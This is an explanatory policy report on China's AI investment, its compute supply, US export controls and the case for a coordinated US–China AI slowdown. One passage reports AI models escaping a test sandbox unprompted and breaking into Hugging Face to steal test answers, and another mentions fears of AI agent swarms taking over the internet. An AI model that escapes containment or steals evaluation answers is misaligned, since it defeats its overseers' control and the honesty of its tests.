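# Chinese AI investment and the case for a coordinated US–China AI slowdown

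## What a coordinated slowdown is and why China is the main objection to it

In a coordinated slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI), several developers or governments deliberately slow the advance of AI capabilities, each on condition that the others do the same. Supporters want to give researchers more time to study why AI systems misbehave, and governments more time to prepare. They would slow the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the leading models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. The main objection is that if the American companies slowed down, China would catch up or take the lead.

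### Compute, training and inference

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train the model, the developer runs text and other data through it, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished model, for customers or for the company's own research. Training and inference both use compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres.

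Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that a run takes six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶ FLOP. Analysts often add up different chips by converting them to a common unit, the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. If it ran at 40% of that speed in practice, one chip would need almost 8,000 years for the run, and a developer who wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips. The chips would also need very fast connections between them, because they must keep exchanging results as the parameters change.

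Training frontier models takes large numbers of chips, and chips are physical goods that a government can count or refuse to sell. The United States and its allies already use export controls to limit sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

Inference looks less harmless than it used to, because companies now use their models to do AI research, and running many copies of a good model inside a laboratory can speed up work on the next one. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement.

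### Slowing, pausing, and who takes part

A pause stops frontier AI capabilities from advancing for a time, while a slowdown, which most American advocates in 2026 chose to call "pacing", lets them advance at a lower rate. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, includes an option for each. If a government required companies to use all their compute for inference for outside customers, they would have none left for training, which amounts to a pause. If it instead required 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the companies must publish, about 5% would remain for improving capabilities, so progress would slow.

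Who takes part matters at least as much. A single company can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it delayed a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because the company's other research continued, though he thought the true figure was a little higher. A domestic slowdown covers every company in one country, and an allied slowdown extends the same limits to other democracies, but only a US–China slowdown covers China, the country most likely to overtake the US.

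The word "unilateral" is ambiguous here because it can describe a company or a country acting alone. If a US law held all American laboratories to the same limit, OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down without losing ground to each other, but the United States would still be slowing down without China.

### From the 2023 letter to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory stopped. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, added a trigger that the letter lacked. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model failed, its developer and the others would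 pause related work. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of that time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study. That argument is fair for research but weaker for diplomacy, because governments could have spent those years working out how to inspect each other's laboratories, whatever the models could do.

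Amodei came late to the idea of slowing down. In January 2026, he called China the country "with the greatest likelihood of surpassing the United States" in AI (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). At the time, he also thought a slowdown was essentially impossible because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed down (Puel, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, 2026).

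The mood in the companies shifted in July. OpenAI had put two of its models, one of them unreleased, in a test environment meant to keep them off the internet, and had removed their guardrails for a hacking test. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that, without being told to, the models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading proponent of going faster, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

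On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when the blogger thezvi reproduced it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 a few days later (Willison 2026). The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can learn to understand or control the systems, and that each company and each country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

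The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This restraint probably explains why such senior people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. The list is weaker evidence of what staff think. The signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind, according to one count that thezvi quotes, based on LinkedIn headcounts.

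This reasoning treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody raced. The usual solution is an agreement that each side can check. A September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the laboratories to negotiate one among themselves immediately, with independent verification, on the grounds that governments were likely to move too slowly. Such a deal could resolve the dilemma between OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would not restrain Chinese competitors unless they joined.

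In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and could outpace people's ability to control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that a swarm of AI agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage, and he feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

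His plan has three steps, which he says the parties need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside experts ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
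3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with due attention to the difficulty of verifying them.

Amodei insists that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out principles for US legislation and again rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and he points out that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race.

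### The China objection, step by step

China sets the limit in Amodei's plan. American companies, he writes, can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party; beyond that, those projects would pull ahead. He cites the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who in June had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported. Others take the same worry as a reason to reject a slowdown altogether. Written out, the argument runs:

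1. Chinese companies and the Chinese state are investing heavily in AI.
2. Investment buys compute.
3. Compute buys capability.
4. So a United States that slows down alone loses its lead.
5. So the United States should slow down only if China verifiably does too, or not at all.

The following sections test each step separately, beginning with investment. A step may be true in a weaker sense than the argument needs. For example, China's investment could be very large by any ordinary standard and still small next to American spending, in which case saying that China invests "heavily" would give the argument little support.

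China can turn money into compute only if it can buy chips or make them. Testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. If export controls hold, large Chinese investments may buy fairly little compute.

Capability depends strongly on compute, but not only on compute. Anthropic, in its scenarios for 2028, calls compute "the most important ingredient" for frontier models. A follower can also learn from published research, steal methods, or practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese companies owe much of their progress to such borrowing, the objection depends less on what China spends. It also becomes weaker in one respect, because slower American progress would leave less to borrow.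 The AI Futures Project makes this case for domestic pacing, arguing that the American models Chinese companies could distil or steal would be less capable.

How long a lead lasts depends partly on its size and on how much the leader slows down. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead and both countries would advance equally fast at full speed. If China continues at full speed and the United States slows to a fraction *r* of it, China draws level after *L* / (1 − *r*) months. An eight-month lead therefore lasts eight months if the United States stops completely and sixteen if it goes at half speed. Either way, the United States has given up eight months of progress by the time the two are level. Amodei's limit follows from this. The calculation assumes that Chinese speed does not depend on American speed. The lead would last longer if a slower United States left China with less to borrow,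 and it would run out sooner if Chinese compute grew faster.

The argument also assumes that losing the lead would be a disaster, a premise the numbered version leaves out. Amodei argues that Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies are trying to avoid and, even if nothing went wrong, could then dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and whether it would last beyond the next model release, since drones also require factories, minerals and trained engineers. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei implies, without evidence,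 that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Both are reasonable complaints about a short passage, but neither shows that a large and lasting Chinese lead would be harmless.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not follow as stated, because it overlooks Amodei's recommendation that the United States slow down alone, by less than its lead, while seeking a wider agreement. Whether that is enough depends on how much time the safety work needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China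 seemed set on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Those who say "not at all" usually argue that the United States could never be sure China was keeping its side of a deal, and so has no choice but to race. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) rejects this view. It argues that sceptics demand tamper-proof monitoring technology that does not yet exist, when human inspectors from each country could verify compliance in the other's laboratories using logs that companies already keep, though both governments would have to let them in.

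## How much Chinese companies and the Chinese state spend on AI

Published figures for Chinese AI investment range from about $12 billion to about $140 billion a year, mostly because they measure different things. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $12.4 billion for China and $285.9 billion for the United States, 23 times as much. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, the rating agency Moody's expects capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power supply) by China's leading technology companies to reach about $140 billion in 2026, up from $65 billion in 2025. It expects six American hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest data centres) to spend more than $785 billion, between five and six times as much.

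### What each measure counts

The AI Index counts money that outside investors, such as venture capital and private equity funds, put into AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The American total therefore includes OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025. The index would not count servers that Alibaba bought with its own profits or ByteDance bought with a bank loan. This matters a great deal for China, where established internet companies pay for much of the AI build-out themselves. The index also leaves out state funds, so Stanford HAI warns that its comparison probably understates Chinese spending. Growth in 2025 was also unusually lopsided, with American private investment rising by 160% and Chinese by 32%. Since 2013, the United States has attracted $757 billion, less than six times China's $132 billion.

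Capital expenditure is the better measure here because the China objection is about compute, and capital expenditure includes most spending on compute. However, it omits researchers' salaries, electricity and most rented computing power, and it includes assets unrelated to AI. Tencent's definition, in a note to its results announcement (腾讯's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026)), covers land, office campuses and intellectual property as well as computers and data centres. Amazon's capital budget includes warehouses.

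Adding the two measures would count some money twice. If a start-up raises a billion dollars and spends it renting Alibaba's servers, it is paying for machines that Alibaba has already counted as capital expenditure.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu

Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company that also develops the Qwen models, announced in February 2025 that it would invest RMB 380 billion in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That is about $57 billion at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate in its latest results. Its spending has run well ahead of the plan. Capital expenditure rose from RMB 86 billion in the year to March 2025 to 126 billion in the year to March 2026, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies (BOFIT). Alibaba then spent RMB 67.8 billion in the June quarter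 and 50.5 billion in the September quarter, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). If the three years began in April 2025, its capital expenditure has reached 64% of the planned total in half the time, although a small part of it will have gone on things other than AI and cloud.

The headline figure of RMB 380 billion was too low as a forecast. In November 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called the plan a bit conservative (Yicai Global's *Alibaba's Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*). A year later, he told investors that new export controls on computing power might lead Alibaba to lower its long-term compute targets and its total investment, though he still expected spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, as 饶 reports. The two statements are compatible if Alibaba had meanwhile raised its target well above RMB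 380 billion and may now cut that higher target.

Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat and a large games business, has accelerated its spending the most. Its capital expenditure rose from about RMB 32 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8 billion in the second and 81.4 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure was 527% higher than a year earlier, but the year-earlier figure was abnormally low because Tencent could not get enough AI chips in 2025 and spent less than planned (Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary*). Spending over the first nine months grew 179%, which is a fairer measure of the increase.

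The RMB 81.4 billion figure understates what Tencent paid out that quarter because capital expenditure excludes its large advance payments for computing power, which accountants count under operating cash flow. 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) puts these prepayments at about RMB 86 billion. Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus RMB 69.1 billion, and would have been plus RMB 16.9 billion without them. Adding the RMB 65.1 billion that Tencent paid for capital goods in the quarter brings the total to about RMB 151 billion, or $22.5 billion, in three months. Multiplying that by four would not give a sound annual estimate, because Tencent's James Mitchell said that the payments had been abnormally high, that prepayments would decline, and that some quarters might even see reversals (Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain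 at Peak Levels Through 2027*).

Baidu, the search company, is much smaller and is finding the spending harder to afford. It cut capital expenditure from RMB 11.4 billion in the June quarter to RMB 7.3 billion in the September quarter, while its advertising revenue fell 22% from a year earlier (凤凰网财经's *百度三季度收入持平利润大降* (2026)). Its managers say new investment will speed up next year as far as customer demand and payback times allow, and that they will not blindly chase foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products are built on (DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力，AI云收入增速将保持在80%以上*).

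Together, the three companies spent RMB 132 billion in the June quarter and RMB 139 billion in the September quarter. The total rose because Tencent's spending jumped by more than the other two companies' spending fell.

### ByteDance

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, probably spends more than any of them, but its spending is the least certain. It is not listed on a stock exchange and publishes no full accounts, so every figure comes from unnamed people who talked to journalists.

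SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025), which relays a *Financial Times* story, reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capital expenditure of RMB 160 billion (about $23 billion) for 2026, slightly more than the RMB 150 billion of 2025. About RMB 85 billion of the 2026 total was for AI processors. Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026) reported that by early May the company had raised the plan by at least 25%, partly because memory chips had become more expensive. That brings the total to at least RMB 200 billion (about $30 billion). Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was discussing spending up to $70 billion, more than twice that amount.

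In May, the $70 billion was the upper end of a range under discussion, although many later comparisons use it without qualification. In September, news reports still described it as something that ByteDance was considering. Spending that much would also be difficult. If ByteDance kept to a yearly rate of $30 billion until the end of May, it would have to spend $57.5 billion in the remaining seven months, or almost $25 billion a quarter. That is twice Tencent's capital expenditure in its record quarter.

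ByteDance's capital budget nonetheless appears to have grown considerably. The company sought to borrow $20 billion, and banks were so willing to lend that it raised the loan to $29.6 billion, at a lower margin over the benchmark interest rate than it had paid before (丁 (2026), in *银行"抢着借钱"，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*). However, the loan's official purpose is general, and the parties had not yet signed it in early September. ByteDance's net profit margin fell from 21% in 2024 to about 16.7% in the first half of 2026, which *The Information* attributed mainly to AI investment, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). The decline is weak evidence of the size of the capital budget, because a company deducts the cost of a server from its profits over several years.

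### What the state adds

State support reaches AI companies through many channels, and hardly any have a published yearly total for AI. The best-documented are government guidance funds, investment funds that the state sets up both to earn a return and to promote its priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. The $184 billion averages less than $8 billion a year over 24 years, though recent years were probably higher, and people often compare the full total with a single year of American investment. It is still large for public spending. According to Stanford HAI, US government contracts and grants for AI came to about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, although the government doesn't get grant money back, whereas a fund may recover its investment.

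In March 2025 the government announced a $138 billion venture capital fund for AI and other advanced technologies. The third phase of the national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, started in 2024 with registered capital of RMB 344 billion, or about $51 billion. Neither sum is a yearly AI budget, because fund managers commit the money over many years and both funds invest in more than AI. The Big Fund invests in chip factories, which also make chips for phones and cars, and in their suppliers.

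China's three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, spend directly on compute by building data centres, and they rent out the computing power. Most of their investment still goes into networks. China Mobile, the largest, budgeted about RMB 37 billion for computing in 2025, roughly a quarter of its capital expenditure.

Local governments mostly make compute cheaper for others. Some issue compute vouchers, which start-ups use to pay part of their bill for rented servers and the city later redeems. Others subsidise electricity for data centres. Moody's also lists cheap land, access to green energy, infrastructure subsidies, faster approvals and tax breaks. These subsidies let companies build more for the same money, so they do not show up as larger budgets.

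"AI Plus", the policy that observers mention most often, is a programme by China's cabinet, the State Council, to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, transport, education and public administration. It has no single budget to include in a national total. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes it as one reason Chinese developers care more about adoption than about building the largest possible computing clusters. Ministry spending on AI in hospitals counts as Chinese AI investment in a broad sense, but it does little to help China build a frontier model.

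### An estimate for 2026

The estimates for 2026 start from the companies' reported figures and fill in only what is missing. Alibaba's results imply that it spent about RMB 28 billion from January to March, and the next two quarters bring the total to 146 billion. The low estimate assumes that Alibaba's last quarter matches its September quarter, and the high estimate assumes that it matches the June quarter. Tencent has reported RMB 166 billion over nine months. Its June quarter was smaller than its September quarter, so the low estimate uses the June figure for the last quarter and the high estimate uses the September figure. Baidu is missing two quarters, and the low estimate fills both with the lower of its two known quarters, while the high estimate uses the higher. ByteDance's range runs from the early-May plan to the largest sum reported in late May.

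| 2026, billions of US dollars | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 29 | 32 |
| Tencent | 33 | 37 |
| Baidu | 5 | 6 |
| ByteDance | 30 | 70 |
| **Four companies** | **97** | **145** |
| State operators, local governments and smaller companies | 10 | 30 |
| **Total** | **107** | **175** |

The range of $10 billion to $30 billion for state operators and the rest is a rough estimate. China Mobile's computing budget alone is more than $5 billion, so $10 billion for the whole group seems a safe minimum. The upper figure allows for spending on data centres that no published source totals.

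The table deliberately leaves out several large sums. Guidance funds and vouchers often pay for servers the table already counts, and ByteDance's loan pays for spending already in ByteDance's row. The table omits the Big Fund's investment in chip factories because the American total omits chip factories too. Tencent's prepayments are the most doubtful omission, because they may pay for machines that another company owns and the table therefore doesn't include. Adding the RMB 86 billion would raise the total by about $13 billion.

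On these figures, the six American hyperscalers spend between 4.5 and 7.3 times as much as all of China. The comparison slightly favours China, because the American side leaves out smaller cloud companies and public money. If only companies are counted on both sides, the range is 5.4 to 8.1. Even if the high allowance for the state and smaller companies were doubled to $60 billion, the hyperscalers would still spend nearly four times as much, so uncertainty about state spending is a smaller problem than it looks. Uncertainty about ByteDance's spending matters more, because it accounts for $40 billion of the $68 billion gap between the low and high totals. Moody's forecast of $140 billion would be hard to reach unless ByteDance spent close to $70 billion, and for the reasons above, the true total is more likely to be some way below the top of the range.

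The table covers all capital expenditure, only part of which goes to AI. If a fifth of the four companies' budgets went on offices, land and ordinary servers, the totals would fall to about $88 billion and $146 billion. No company publishes the exact split, but Alibaba seems to spend mostly on computing. Its finance chief said in November 2025 that about RMB 120 billion had gone into AI and cloud infrastructure over four quarters (Alibaba), which is close to its total capital expenditure for the fiscal year that ended six months after those quarters. American budgets also include warehouses and ordinary servers, so deducting such items from both sides would leave the ratio much the same.

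The same money also buys more in China of everything except chips. Moody's finds that buildings, cooling and related equipment cost significantly less per megawatt there than in the United States. Suppose a Chinese company spends half its budget on chips, as in ByteDance's December plan, and the other half buys 1.5 times as much as it would in America. The whole budget then buys 1.25 times as much, and a ratio of six falls to 4.8. This assumes that Chinese companies can buy the same chips at the same price, which export controls largely prevent.

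The research firm Rhodium Group, which BOFIT cites, estimated that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025 as Chinese companies did. The first premise of the China objection is therefore true only in its weaker sense. Chinese companies spend more than $100 billion a year, which is probably more than companies in any other country except the United States, but American companies spend several times as much.

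### Why Chinese budgets stay smaller

American hyperscalers can invest more than Chinese companies because their other businesses earn more. This is Moody's main explanation, and the Chinese companies' accounts support it. In the year to March 2026, Alibaba's capital expenditure was two and a half times its operating income of RMB 50 billion (Alibaba). ByteDance earned roughly $50 billion in 2025, so a $70 billion budget would exceed a full year's profit. In the September quarter, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all had negative free cash flow, for a combined minus RMB 108 billion. Tencent went from RMB 102 billion of net cash to nearly RMB 14 billion of net debt within a year.

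None of these companies is about to run out of money. Alibaba held RMB 521 billion in cash and other liquid investments in March 2026 and raised another HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) by selling new shares in August. Moody's thinks both the Chinese and American companies have reserves for 12 to 24 months of elevated spending before their credit quality suffers materially. But a company cannot draw on its reserves year after year, and Alibaba's finance chief, Toby Xu, now says he wants free cash flow to turn positive as early as possible (陈 (2026), in *阿里最新财报*).

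Chip supply, as well as money, limits how much Chinese companies spend on AI. Tencent's shortfall in 2025 is the clearest example, since the company had the cash and said its strategy had not changed. US export controls are only part of the cause, because Beijing has also limited imports of some chips that Washington allows, to protect its own chipmakers. When chips are scarce, a larger budget may only secure a place in the queue, and Tencent's huge prepayments suggest that it was worried about supply. If so, relaxing export controls would probably raise Chinese spending quickly.

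A July 2026 commentary in Caixin Global puts more weight on the wider economy. American investors have been willing to finance enormous losses in the hope of later breakthroughs, while Chinese capital markets are subdued. Lower wages in China weaken the incentive to replace workers with AI, and a long property slump has reduced companies' expected profits. The commentary also argues that AI benefits society more than the companies that build it, so private investors everywhere will spend too little. In the United States, an exuberant stock market makes up for this. China has no such market, and the commentary recommends using state-backed finance and bank credit instead, even if some projects are wasted. Beijing could do this, so current spending is an unreliable guide to what China would spend if its leaders came to see frontier AI as urgent.

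### How fast the spending is growing

Moody's expects Chinese capital expenditure to grow by 115% in 2026 and by 18% in 2027, when it would reach $165 billion. Part of the increase comes from higher prices. Alibaba cites more expensive chip components as one reason for its higher spending, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects equipment prices to stay high through 2027 and then fall substantially. BOFIT reports that the value of China's chip imports rose by 58% in the first seven months of 2026 while the volume rose by only about 8%, which means the average price rose by nearly half. These figures cover chips of every kind, and American buyers face higher prices too, but Chinese companies that double their spending clearly do not get twice as many machines.

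The companies' own expectations for 2027 are consistent with a slower rise. Tencent plans to keep its spending near its current peak. ByteDance is again the exception, as its AI spending could reportedly reach $100 billion if business conditions stay good. If it did, and the other three matched the high estimate for their 2026 spending, the four would spend about $175 billion, slightly more than Moody's expects.

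American spending is growing as well. Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced plans to spend $650 billion, according to Brookings. By September the figure had risen to $725 billion (鞭牛士's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026)). That $75 billion increase was larger than Moody's total for the leading Chinese companies in 2025. Moody's expects the six American hyperscalers to spend close to $1 trillion in 2027, about six times its Chinese forecast for that year and a slightly wider gap than in 2026.

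## How much computing power the spending buys

Money buys less AI computing power in China than in the United States. Export controls keep Nvidia's newest chips out of China, so Chinese companies pay high prices for older ones or buy less powerful domestic chips. In October 2026, a university's procurement notice listed two Nvidia H200s at RMB 437,350 (about $65,000) each (EconoTimes, *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*, 2026). The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed. By January 2026, most of Nvidia's AI revenue came from a newer chip, the B300 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). The B300 is about two and a half times as fast as the H200.

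Chinese companies get their compute from licensed imports, domestic chips, smuggling, and rented data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total from all four at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, converting each chip by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. A colleague at ChinaTalk who had not seen that figure estimated how much compute China's AI workloads must need, and reached 2.8 million. The match offers limited reassurance, because the colleague's method involved a good deal of guesswork and, as the colleague concedes, both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

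### The US export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China and normally refuses to grant one. The requirement also applies to Chinese companies abroad. In guidance on its existing rules, BIS told exporters to keep seeking licences for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

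In January 2026 BIS made an exception for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, and it now reviews them case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires chips to have a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 to qualify for this review. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. A B300 is far over the limit.

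The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and China may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers do. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. The H200s therefore travel from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff on them. The exception does not cover Chinese companies' sites in third countries, for which BIS still refuses export licenses by default.

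Until November, the rules covered chips that Chinese companies bought but largely missed chips they rented. A Malaysian company could buy Nvidia's best hardware and rent it to ByteDance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that gap. It took effect on 19 November, the day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists the new chip restrictions among the frictions around the meeting. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

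Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will supply a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 750 H100s, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s, so the threshold is low enough to cover large training runs. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting chips between sites, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts networked data centres together. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

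The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is American. The rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have AI chips made at foreign factories. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days and the government never enforced.

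Two provisions could allow a lot of remote access. BIS will judge licence applications for remote access case by case, so the same text could result in a near-ban or in fairly open access. The text also exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick the videos or products a user sees. ByteDance runs some of the largest recommenders in the world, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether a rented chip was ranking videos or training a language model.

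### Licensed chips

For most of 2026, Beijing limited H200 imports more than Washington did. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent (counting subsidiaries), 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. But the records date from 11 May and are labelled "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out, so they don't show how many chips China received.

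The first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August. Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). American rules discourage shipments to Chinese companies' sites in third countries. Hong Kong suits both governments, because US export law treats it as part of China and Beijing does not treat it as part of the mainland. But it lacks the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

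Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Reuters has reported that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. If all ten had received 10,000, the total would be only 100,000.

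Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed AI chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation there in the latest quarter and had no plans to ship more. She did not explain why (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips, far fewer than the estimated 600,000 in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have sold the rest in other quarters or not yet recorded the sales, or the Hong Kong estimate may be much too high.

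### Domestic chips and the 4% claim

Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, ahead of others such as Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba. James writes that domestic designers now dominate the Chinese market, with Nvidia mostly shut out. They would dominate it even with a small output, so their market share is a poor measure of how much compute they supply.

Manufacturing limits that output. The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls stop China from buying EUV machines. Chinese factories use an older generation of machines and expose the same layer several times to get fine enough lines, which takes longer and produces more faulty chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, because a fast processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. According to Anthropic, China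 cannot yet make this memory at scale, so a factory with plenty of finished processors may still be unable to turn them into usable AI chips.

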